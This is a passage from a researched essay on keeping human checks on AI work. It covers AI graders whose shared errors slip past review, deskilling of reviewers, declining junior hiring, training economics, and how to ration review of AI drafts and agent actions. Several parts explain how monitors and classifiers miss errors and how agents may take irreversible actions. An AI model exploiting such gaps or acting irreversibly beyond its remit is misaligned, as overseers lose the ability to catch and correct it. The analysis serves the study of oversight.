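Formal proof can replace human reading of code for any property that people have stated precisely and confirmed is the right one. People then review the property once instead of every program that must satisfy it. This works for memory safety and arithmetic limits, but it cannot settle whether a claimant had a good reason to leave a job.

Action classifiers can replace routine approval requests where a mistake is easy to undo. People add little when they face dozens of these decisions an hour. A person still needs to decide whether to allow an action that might destroy a company's records, because missing even a few percent of harmful actions is too many when the harm is irreversible, and because the classifier's mistakes are typically about what the user wanted.

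AI graders, panels and debates are better suited to directing human review than to replacing it. An institution could let a grader work alone on low-stakes cases if people had measured its error rate on similar ones, but that rate can't be determined from the grader's own verdicts. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI can make more work appear verified while errors the systems share go undetected.

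Suppose an office has two models decide the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and a person reviews only those on which they disagree. Each model gets 100 cases wrong.

| Error correlation | Disagreements for a person to review | Errors that nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 126 | 37 |
| 0.56 | 79 | 60 |

As the correlation rises, the reviewer's workload falls and more errors go unnoticed. A manager who saw disagreements drop from 180 to 79 might conclude that the models were improving, even though six times as many errors were getting through. To detect such errors, the office needs people to decide some of the cases on which the models agree, without seeing the models' answers. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure how accurate AI judges are and which mistakes they share.

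## Does working with AI weaken the skill to check it?

People who decide cases without seeing the models' answers need the skill to do the work themselves. Reviewers also need that skill to notice when a draft ruling has ignored half the evidence. If people keep the skill only by using it, giving the work to AI could gradually weaken human checks on AI.

### The ironies of automation

Psychologists saw this problem in factories and cockpits decades ago. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) points out that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable may automate most of their work, but still leaves them the tasks the designer does not know how to automate. Operators then have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

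Taking over from a machine requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may no longer have the skill to take over. Machines also tend to fail when the process is behaving strangely, which is when the operator needs more skill than usual. Operators get less practice as machines improve, and Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

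Losing a skill is different from never acquiring it. The operators of the first automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge reports a concern that the plants relied on skills later operators would not have. Classroom teaching was a poor substitute, because people understand and remember little of what they never practise. A refresher course might restore the skill of a doctor who read scans for 20 years before AI arrived, but a doctor who has always worked with AI may never have learned it.

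Bainbridge also pointed out that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no sound way to tell which of the computer's decisions to reject. Practice cannot solve this problem. Doctors reviewing a diagnostic system that outperforms them are in the same position, so keeping their skills may be necessary for good review but not enough.

### Learning a programming library with AI

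In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn less when AI helps them with an unfamiliar task. They recruited 52 developers who regularly used the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. More than half had coded for at least seven years.

The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two coding tasks, with written instructions and web search. Half of them, chosen at random, also had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

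Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, reports that the AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67 percent. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The effect size was 0.738 standard deviations (p = 0.010). If scores follow a bell curve, the average developer without AI did better than about 77 percent of those with it. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

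The gap was largest on debugging questions, which asked developers to find and explain faults in code, although Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare question types. Debugging is also the skill closest to reviewing AI-written code. The typical developer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the typical developer with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think the developers without AI learned by fixing their errors.

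Some developers learned well with AI. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How developers used AI | Developers | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
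| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The groups are tiny, and developers chose how to use the assistant. Struggling developers may have relied on it more, which would produce low scores even if the AI did no harm.

A quiz taken minutes after a short task cannot show whether the gap would last. Developers in the AI group might have caught up after a few weeks of using Trio at work, where they would have had more reason to learn it. The quiz also did not include reviewing AI-written code, so the debugging scores are only indirect evidence of how often reviewers catch errors. Shen and Tamkin expect agents that write whole programs to reduce learning further, but they tested only a chat assistant.

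AI may also make people less willing to persist. In an experiment described in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that would give the answer. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI did worse on these and were more likely to give up, although the sudden change may have discouraged them.

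### When AI improves learning

Other experiments have found that people learn more with AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been free to use it for the essay scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, or about 0.2 standard deviations.

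Both experiments offered people the same model, GPT-4o, for the same length of time, so the model is unlikely to explain the opposite results. The instructions and incentives may help explain them. Shen and Tamkin told developers to finish as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn and rewarded them for doing well. An office with a backlog is probably more like Shen and Tamkin's experiment.

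How people used AI mattered here too. Most of the students who used it asked for explanations, but about 9 percent, probably around seven students, only had it do the work. Graders rated that group's first essays far above those of students without AI, but that advantage was gone a week later, when everyone wrote unaided.

Stronger evidence comes from experiments that randomly choose which people to steer towards a particular way of using the same tool, for example by giving them a tutor that withholds answers. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four, steering learners to do more of the thinking themselves raised their later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the other two, it made no clear difference.

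The largest trial covers whole university courses. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, invited instructors to build AI tools for their own classes, such as tutors that ask questions and simulated clients for students to interview. The trial involved 7,200 students over three semesters, and the researchers randomly assigned classes to start using the tools immediately or a term later. The tools raised scores on exams taken without AI by 0.26 standard deviations when the researchers compared classes, and by 0.32 when they compared students.

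The confidence interval for the class comparison runs from 0.02 to 0.51, so the true gain could be large or close to zero. Instructors who redesign a course may also teach it better in other ways, and the trial cannot separate those improvements from the effect of the redesign. Students in the comparison classes could presumably still use ordinary chatbots, so the result supports well-designed tools more than AI in general.

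AI tutors have also matched human ones. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a British trial by Google and the education company Eedi in which 165 pupils received mathematics help by chat. Pupils with an AI tutor later solved 66.2 percent of problems on new topics, compared with 60.7 percent for those with a human tutor, although human experts checked every message the AI drafted. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains on the GRE, an American test for graduate admission.

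Most of these studies are of students, whose aim is to learn, whereas professionals use AI to get work finished. The few workplace studies have mixed results. Contractor and Reyes cite one in which using an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. The senior lawyers may have known enough to learn from the drafts.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

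Evidence that people lose skills they already have comes mainly from colonoscopy. A doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while AI software marks suspicious areas on the screen. The doctor has to spot any adenoma the software misses, so a doctor's detection rate without AI is a reasonable guide to the skill needed to check the software.

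Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the following three months, they used AI on some days but not others. On the days without AI, they found adenomas in 22.4 percent of 648 patients. The drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

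However, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the same time, on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each inspection lasted, so they could not check whether doctors had rushed.

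Some of the other results also fit poorly with a loss of skill. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists this among the published objections to the study. Even on days with AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a lower share than before AI was introduced. A change in the patients could explain the lower rates both with and without AI. In a reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and two co-authors described the work as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

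Two later studies found no decline. In one of them, a Japanese hospital installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms and followed its doctors for three years. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 of the patients and found that detection without AI did not decline. But doctors may improve with ordinary experience over three years, which could hide some loss of skill.

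In Norway, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) counted how often the doctors found a polyp, or growth, of at least five millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
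| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of roughly five percentage points. AI had not improved their results, so they may never have come to depend on it. Among the inexperienced doctors, an average of about 17 months passed between the first and last phases, long enough for them to have improved regardless of AI.

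The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. If so, the Polish doctors may have fallen out of the habit of searching carefully without losing the ability to recognise an adenoma. That would be easier to reverse, but doctors could still miss adenomas in the meantime.

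There is very little evidence on whether trainees who work with AI fail to acquire the skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who trained without it. But the study looked back at the records of only six doctors.

Outside medicine, researchers have relied more on what people think of their own abilities. In interviews for *Resume-ing Control* (2026), some junior recruiters feared that they could not do parts of their job without AI. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed people's use of AI over three rounds of surveys and inferred that their ability to verify answers was eroding. This inference was based largely on their confidence, which can fall because people have lost a skill or because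 they now judge it more realistically.

### Does it matter if AI does the task better?

Few people mind that calculators have made them worse at long division. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that a doctor performing a colonoscopy who no longer has to search every frame for polyps can concentrate on exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding what to do about the growths found. They call this skill reallocation, and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or wrong.

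The calculator comparison works because checking a calculator's answer takes a different skill from the one the calculator replaces. Someone who has forgotten long division can still see that 4,000 divided by 20 is not 2,000, because a rough estimate is enough. People who rely on a proof checker need to understand what the proof establishes, but they do not need to know how to write proofs. In colonoscopy, however, doctors search for missed polyps with the same skill that the software replaces.

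A better AI can make up for lost skill. Suppose the software finds 90 of every 100 polyps, and a skilled doctor spots half of the ten it misses, for a total of 95. If the doctor's skill fades and they spot only one, the total falls to 91. An upgrade that found 96 on its own would leave patients better off than the old software did with the skilled doctor. But before relying on that figure, the hospital needs to know how many polyps the upgrade misses. Finding out usually takes doctors who can still spot them, or years of waiting to see which patients develop cancer.

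As reviewers lose skill, their review can also start to add more errors than it removes. In the earlier example of 10,000 decisions, reviewers who caught half of the AI's 200 errors and wrongly overrode 1 percent of its correct decisions reduced the total only slightly, to 198. If their catch rate fell to 30 percent, the total would rise to 238. The office could then drop the review and accept the loss of skill. That may be the right choice where mistakes are minor and the AI's error rate is well established, but it is dangerous where a few of the errors are catastrophic.

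People need their skills most when the AI fails, so an AI's average reliability does not make it safe to lose them. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) argues that losing routine skills looks harmless if AI is always available and reliable, but not where the tool is weakest or absent. For example, hospital staff still have to examine patients if their software stops working for a day.

Nevada's referees could lose some of their skill at drafting without much harm. They still conduct the hearings, so they keep practising how to question witnesses and judge their truthfulness. But the AI now makes the first attempt at applying the law to what the referees have heard, so they get less practice at this skill, which they need to notice when a draft cites the wrong law.

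## Is AI closing the route by which juniors become experts?

Nevada's longer-serving referees learned to apply the law by writing rulings themselves, but new referees may rarely have to. Law firms, hospitals and software companies used to give juniors the routine work that AI can now do, and some may stop hiring them. When the people who can check AI judgement today retire, their successors will need to have had somewhere to learn how.

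### How juniors pay for their training

Much of an expert's skill is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people learn by practising and working beside experts. Teaching it takes senior people's time, and it is not obvious who should pay for that. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that firms are reluctant to teach skills that are useful at any firm, because a rival can hire the trained employee.

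Juniors usually can't pay for training either. Ide (2026) explains in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* that they can't simply borrow against their future earnings, because a lender can't repossess knowledge and outsiders can't verify that the expert passed it on.

So juniors exchange their work for training. A law firm can bill 400 to 600 dollars an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, according to the economist Luis Garicano's essay *The AI Becker problem* (Silicon Continent). The associate accepts lower pay in return for training, and the firm recovers its costs before the associate can leave. Fudenberg and Rayo (2019), in *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship*, show that under the contract that is best for the employer, apprentices work inefficiently hard for little or no pay.

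Suppose a junior produces work worth 90,000 dollars a year, earns 60,000 and takes up 30,000 dollars' worth of senior colleagues' time. The firm breaks even, so it loses nothing if a rival later hires the junior. If AI can do half of that work for almost nothing, the junior's contribution falls to 45,000 dollars and the firm loses 45,000 a year. For the firm to break even again, the junior would have to accept a salary of 15,000 dollars, which few people could live on.

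### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence on whether juniors are losing these jobs comes from the American payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP's monthly records of 3.5 to 5 million employees. They ranked occupations by how much of their work a language model could do and divided them into five groups, from least to most exposed.

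Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs (89 rather than 110 young workers for every 100 at the start). By the same measure, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025.

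Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent. The gap among young workers opened because firms hired fewer of them. Young people in the most exposed occupations became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and the drop was at least as large as in the least exposed occupations.

AI may be part of the cause, because the losses depend on how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where AI mostly assists them. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people hand over more tasks, but there was no similar fall where AI mostly assists. The link between handing tasks over and falling employment was steadily weaker in older age groups.

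Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured the effect of AI, and they give several reasons for caution, including education. They compared young people's employment growth in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with that in the fifth least exposed, then adjusted for other differences between the occupations.

| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 (percentage points) |
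|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Working from home | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap, and with all three adjustments it could be due to chance. But it is hard to know whether adjusting for education is right. AI is good at the written-down knowledge that degrees teach, so the adjustment may remove part of AI's effect. Alternatively, graduates may be struggling for an unrelated reason, such as disruption to their studies during the pandemic.

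The exposed occupations were also on an unusual path before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in them grew about 13 percentage points faster than in the least exposed occupations up to a peak in mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30 points relative to them. The reversal of the pandemic boom accounts for about 13 of those points, so about 17 need another explanation.

A third problem is that some results depend on how the researchers set up the analysis. In a summary of the revised paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they acknowledge that estimates that control for each firm's overall hiring still point in the same direction but have become more sensitive to how the analysis is set up.

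The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of jobs was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, which is small enough to be chance. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services but disagree about education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing 24.5 points faster in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may account for about half of that figure. So there is fairly good evidence that fewer young people are starting out in exposed office jobs, but not that the same is happening in hospitals and benefits offices.

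### Interest rates and evidence from other countries

Rising interest rates could also have cut junior hiring. A review by Brookings, an American research institute, describes work by Iscenko and Millet which found that job advertisements fell more in AI-exposed occupations. But the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, when interest rates were rising.

Higher interest rates may well have started the decline, but they poorly explain why it has continued. The gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and adjusting for rates barely changes it. That adjustment isn't conclusive, because it relies on a pre-2020 measure that mostly reflects goods-producing industries and may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work.

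Employers' explanations for hiring cuts are weak evidence of AI's effect. Gizmodo reported that PwC's global chairman said AI was the reason the firm had dropped a plan to hire 100,000 people. The Brookings review warns that blaming AI for a hiring freeze can make a chief executive look better than admitting to having hired too many people after the pandemic.

Evidence from Ireland resembles the American findings. A government report there, also covered by Gizmodo, concluded that firms had adjusted to AI mainly through hiring rather than by pushing out existing staff. The French evidence is less direct. In a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026, Genre and Parpais found that firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French treasury (DG Trésor), says that studies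 cannot yet determine the total effect AI has had on employment.

The Canadian evidence is less clear. In Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. They could not tell whether recent trends came from AI or from other causes, such as adjustment after the pandemic and trade tensions with the United States. In *The Weakest Link*, Royer and Tapp (2026) trace the weakness in Canada's youth labour market mainly to teenagers, whose unemployment rate passed 20 percent by mid-2026. Few teenagers apply for the jobs that train future lawyers or software engineers, so AI is unlikely to be the main cause. The Centre for the Study of Living Standards, which published the report, says the slowing economy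 is part of the explanation.

Still, the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more difficulty getting hired in occupations highly exposed to AI, while people left or lost jobs there at about the same rate as in other occupations. Hiring in exposed occupations has therefore weakened in the United States, Ireland and Canada. AI may not be the cause, since employers also tend to cut recruitment first when the economy slows.

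### Expertise as a stock

Economists have had to rely on models to estimate how many experts there will be in ten years, because even a clear fall in junior employment would not show this.

Catalini and colleagues, who also modelled the cost of verification, treat expertise as a stock that learning fills and time drains. They call the loss of junior work the "Missing Junior Loop". The stock $S_{nm}$ changes at the rate

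$$\dot{S}_{nm} = \delta\,T_e^{\gamma}\,(T_m + \sigma T_{sim})^{1-\gamma} - d\,S_{nm}$$

Here $T_e$ is time in education, $T_m$ is time doing routine work, and $T_{sim}$ is time in simulated practice. The fidelity of the simulation, $\sigma$, ranges from 0 (useless) to 1 (as good as real work). The weight $\gamma$ is high for skills that depend mostly on theory and low for skills learned by doing. Finally, $\delta$ is the speed of learning, and $d$ is the rate at which expertise fades.

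Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.5, $\delta$ is 1 and expertise fades by 10 percent a year. Suppose also that people spend four hours a week on education and nine on routine work, and do no simulations. They gain √(4 × 9) = 6 units of expertise a year, and the stock settles at 60, where gains and losses balance. If AI reduces routine work to one hour a week, the gain falls to 2 units a year and the stock eventually settles at 20.

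The stock declines slowly and would still be about 40 after seven years, so an institution could spend a long time using up skills it was no longer replacing. In Catalini and colleagues' cost formula, a check by someone with a third of the experience costs three times as much at the same wage.

The equation multiplies education by practice, so if practice falls to zero, learning does too, however long people spend in class. Simulation can replace the lost practice if it is good enough. Replacing the eight lost hours of routine work would take 10 hours of simulation at a fidelity of 0.8, or 16 hours at 0.5.

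The equation's main weakness is its assumption that juniors learn nothing from harder work or from reviewing AI output. They probably learn something from both, which would make the loss smaller than the equation implies. But experiments on learning with AI suggest that how much they learn depends heavily on whether they think through the output or merely accept it.

### When training still pays

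Catalini and colleagues assume that firms automate whatever is cheaper to automate. Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, look at this decision more closely and ask when a firm would still profit from training someone.

Their answer builds on an earlier result. Garicano and Rayo (2017), in *Relational knowledge transfers*, found that the most profitable apprenticeship begins with just enough free training for the novice to produce $1/e$, or about 37 percent, of an expert's output. The novice then earns the remaining knowledge by working for it.

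A simplified version shows where $e$ comes from. Suppose an expert produces one unit a year. A novice works for no pay, and can leave at any time and make a living from what they already know. To keep the novice, the firm has to make staying at least as valuable as leaving. If training lasts $T$ years and the interest rate is $r$, the novice's output after $t$ years is then

$$x(t) = e^{-r(T-t)}$$

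The firm keeps this output throughout the training, and its value at the start is $T e^{-rT}$. A longer apprenticeship gives the firm more years of free work, but from a novice who starts out knowing less. The value is highest when $T = 1/r$, so the novice starts at $e^{-1}$, or 37 percent. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the apprenticeship lasts ten years. Garicano and Rayo describe such arrangements as inefficiently long.

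AI changes this because nobody needs a novice whose work is no better than the software's. Garicano and Rayo therefore compare two people, and call the result the expertise leverage ratio:

$$R = \frac{\text{output of a fully trained graduate}}{\text{output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI}}$$

If $R$ is above $e$, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI.

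Suppose a fully trained lawyer at a firm produces work worth $400,000 a year, and a novice has to produce $100,000 to outperform AI. The ratio of the two is 4, so training is safe. In the simplified version, the firm would have trained the novice to produce 37 percent of $400,000, or about $147,000, before asking for anything in return. That is already above the $100,000 threshold, so AI doesn't take away any of the work the firm was relying on.

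If the AI improves so that a novice has to produce 200,000 dollars' worth of work to outperform it, the ratio falls to 2. The firm then has to teach the novice much more before they are useful, which leaves less knowledge to exchange for work. The ten-year apprenticeship shrinks to about seven years. If the same AI also raised the trained lawyer's output to 600,000 dollars, the ratio would be 3 and training would be safe again. Rayo calls this a race between the floor and the ceiling in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026).

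Training can continue when the ratio is below $e$, but it is no longer guaranteed to be profitable. A shorter apprenticeship could be good for juniors, since the old one was too long. The danger is that firms stop taking apprentices at all. Garicano (2025), in *AI and the Future of Talent*, notes that this is more likely where bringing in a new recruit is expensive.

These slides, like an earlier abstract by Garicano and Rayo, divided the expert's output by what AI produces alone. The newer definition may give a lower ratio if the novice also works faster with AI. Suppose AI alone produces $100,000 worth of work, and a novice just skilled enough to improve on it produces $160,000 worth by using it. For a lawyer who produces $400,000 worth, the old ratio is 4, which is above the threshold, and the new one is 2.5, which is below it. A firm applying the rule therefore has to be careful about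 what it measures.

### Who learns from whom

Ide shows that the supply of expertise can suffer even if every junior keeps a job. In this model, people start as novices and later become experts. Novices learn by working beside an expert and reach that expert's level of skill. The best experts can each train several people, so their methods spread from one generation to the next, and that is what makes the economy grow.

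When machines take over some routine tasks, each leading expert needs fewer novices. Less skilled experts, who previously couldn't afford to hire, take on the remaining novices. Output rises immediately because more experts are working with better machines, but some novices now have worse mentors and will later be worse mentors themselves.

Suppose ten experts, each with a skill of 10, employ ten novices apiece. AI then cuts the number of novices each expert needs from ten to six, and the other 40 novices find work with experts whose skill is 5. All 100 novices still have jobs, but the average skill of the next generation falls from 10 to 8.

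The displaced novices would pay to stay with the best experts, since what they learn would raise their earnings for years. But they have no savings and can't borrow, so the most they can offer is to work for nothing, and AI has made that work less valuable. The best experts therefore have too little reason to keep training them.

AI could also have the opposite effect if it saves experts enough supervision time to take on more projects. An expert who needs six novices per project instead of ten, but can run two projects at once, will train 12 people instead of ten. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better, though this is far from settled.

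The assumption that every novice becomes exactly as good as their mentor is strong. A talented junior can overtake an average mentor, and an average lawyer who has time to explain may teach more than a brilliant one who doesn't. But studies of earlier shocks suggest that placements matter. Ide cites research in which young people who started work in a weak labour market got different first jobs, with lasting effects on their earnings and skills.

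### Telling the models apart

The fall in young people's employment in exposed jobs is consistent with all three models, so it cannot show which is right. The models do differ in some of their other predictions.

| Model | Why expertise declines | What the data would show |
|---|---|---|
| Catalini and colleagues | Juniors get less practice | Weaker unaided skills among juniors who do less routine work, even with equally good mentors |
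| Garicano and Rayo | Firms profit less from training | Shorter or fewer training posts where experts produce little more than novices who can just outperform AI |
| Ide | Juniors have weaker mentors | Fewer juniors working with leading experts, even if junior employment is steady |

Testing Ide's model requires records of who works with whom, because payroll totals for an occupation would not show the problem. Ide cites press reports that hint at it, in which graduates take jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. Such moves could also partly explain why the ADP figures look worse than the national survey. If young people have moved from large firms to small ones, ADP's sample would show job losses where people had only changed employers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise this possibility, but they cannot follow people who leave the sample.

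No published study appears to have followed a group of juniors from the loss of entry-level work to weaker oversight later, and it is too early for a conclusive one. Someone who was 22 when ChatGPT came out is about 26 now, and few people are senior reviewers at that age. A good study would compare people who entered the same profession before and after their employers adopted AI, by giving both groups the same AI outputs with known errors at the same stage of their careers. If the later group caught fewer errors, the study would still have to rule out other changes in their training.

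Fewer juniors may not lead to a shortage of experts. If better tools let one expert check twice as much, an institution needs half as many experts for the same amount of checking. But an institution that trains too few juniors can't correct the mistake quickly, because training an expert takes years.

### Paying for practice

If firms stop training juniors because it loses them money, a subsidy could cover the loss. Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme refunds up to 90 percent of wage costs when firms provide certified training, according to Silicon Continent. In the earlier example, AI left the firm losing 45,000 dollars a year on a junior who earned 60,000. A 90 percent refund would be worth 54,000 dollars and turn the loss into a gain of 9,000. Garicano does not report whether the scheme has produced more experts. Such a subsidy would also go to firms that would have trained people anyway.

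Competitors could instead share the cost through an industry-wide training fund. Poaching matters less when all the firms that might hire a trainee have helped pay for the training, though a firm outside the fund could still hire those trainees. Alternatively, according to Kellogg Insight, juniors could repay their employer by accepting lower pay for some years after they qualify. This puts the cost on the juniors, and employers would need a way to enforce the agreement.

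Ide's model suggests that governments should be careful about which junior jobs they subsidise. Subsidising all of them would raise the number of juniors, but they might still learn from weak mentors. Subsidising posts with leading experts would address that problem more directly, if officials could identify those experts.

Rayo prefers to improve education so that graduates can do more than AI when they start work. He recommends teaching general principles that apply to many kinds of work and help people judge AI's output. But AI keeps improving, so universities would have to keep raising the level graduates reach. And in Catalini and colleagues' equation, education is of little use without practice.

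Simulated cases could supply some of the practice juniors need. Catalini and colleagues hope that AI will generate realistic cases suited to each learner, which could teach faster than waiting for the right case at work. The closest result so far comes from the trial across 19 universities, where AI tools such as simulated clients raised exam scores, but higher exam scores don't establish professional expertise. Simulated work also has no customer, so trainees have to practise without pay or find someone else to pay them.

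A firm can also give juniors real work that AI cannot do. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) argues that this is the only entry-level work that still produces experts, provided the juniors are answerable for the results. Juniors, who used to start with the easiest tasks, would then start with the hardest, and the firm would have to accept lower-quality work while they learned. That may be acceptable for a market analysis that a senior colleague can correct, but it is much harder to justify for a difficult diagnosis.

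Juniors can still learn from easier cases if they do them without AI. Nevada could have each new referee write 20 rulings a month without an AI draft. If a ruling took three hours instead of five minutes, each trainee would need about 58 extra hours a month, more than a third of their working time. That is a lot to ask of an agency with a backlog of appeals. But the referees who can spot a wrong citation today learned to do so by writing rulings, and the agency would be setting aside time for practice that used to be a by-product of the work.

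## How can scarce review be put to best use?

Referees have less time to check AI drafts when they also write rulings without AI. Careful review is therefore limited, and an institution that spreads it evenly may give each output too little attention to catch any errors. It can do better by choosing which outputs to check properly and letting some others through unread.

### Choosing what to check

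The simplest rule is to check the outputs most likely to be wrong. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that this can waste effort on mistakes the reviewer has no way to correct. They rank outputs by

$$\text{priority} = \frac{\text{chance of error} \times \text{chance that review can fix it} \times \text{severity}}{\text{cost of review}}$$

Suppose one draft ruling has a 60 percent chance of being wrong, but it depends on medical records the office doesn't have. A referee who spent an hour on it could correct a mistake only 20 percent of the time. Another draft has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, but the referee could check its legal citation in ten minutes and correct a mistake 90 percent of the time. If a wrong ruling costs the claimant $1,000, an hour of review prevents an average of $120 of harm on drafts of the first kind and $1,080 on drafts of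 the second.

Park and colleagues tested the idea on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with capacity to review 144. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by priority both selected almost only wrong answers, but the evidence was enough to correct about 102 of the answers chosen by priority, compared with 43 of those chosen by risk. No people took part, and fixed rules determined which errors counted as correctable.

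However, ranking by priority left more of the severe errors unreviewed. It also never selected answers that overstated how far a finding applied, because the formula rated them as hard to fix. The test gave no credit for withholding a bad answer, but a reviewer who can't correct a dangerous output can often still stop it, so severity should usually count for more than it did in this test.

Another approach is to send people where the AI is least certain. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) divides the review of a scientific paper into ten aspects, so that a person can concentrate on those the AI is unsure about. The gains may be modest. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) uses early human checks to learn where more would be most useful. This method was as accurate as spreading checks evenly, but needed up to 22.7 percent fewer checks in one setting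 and 4.5 percent fewer in another. Neither approach helps much with mistakes that the AI makes confidently.

An action's effects on other people are another reason to review it. Shi and DiFranzo would place checkpoints where an action affects people who never agreed to delegate it, before consequential or hard-to-reverse changes, and where uncertainty is high.

### What counts as reversible?

Mistakes that the office can undo need less checking beforehand, but fewer actions are fully reversible than one might think. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes, from those that only read data to those that nobody can reverse. The earlier state can be restored exactly only if a complete record of it exists, whoever is responsible can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. Deleting an agent's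 public post fails the last condition because people may already have read it.

Undoing an action can also do damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file, they recovered the original text but erased edits that someone else had made since. Merging the versions worked when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to resolve overlapping edits.

Classifying actions by reversibility is difficult. Sufi reviewed 148 of the 536 tools in the pair's registry, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed, and agreed with the registry on only 75. Sufi rated 67 of the other 73 as less reversible than their original labels indicated. An office that relied on those labels might therefore let through actions it could not undo.

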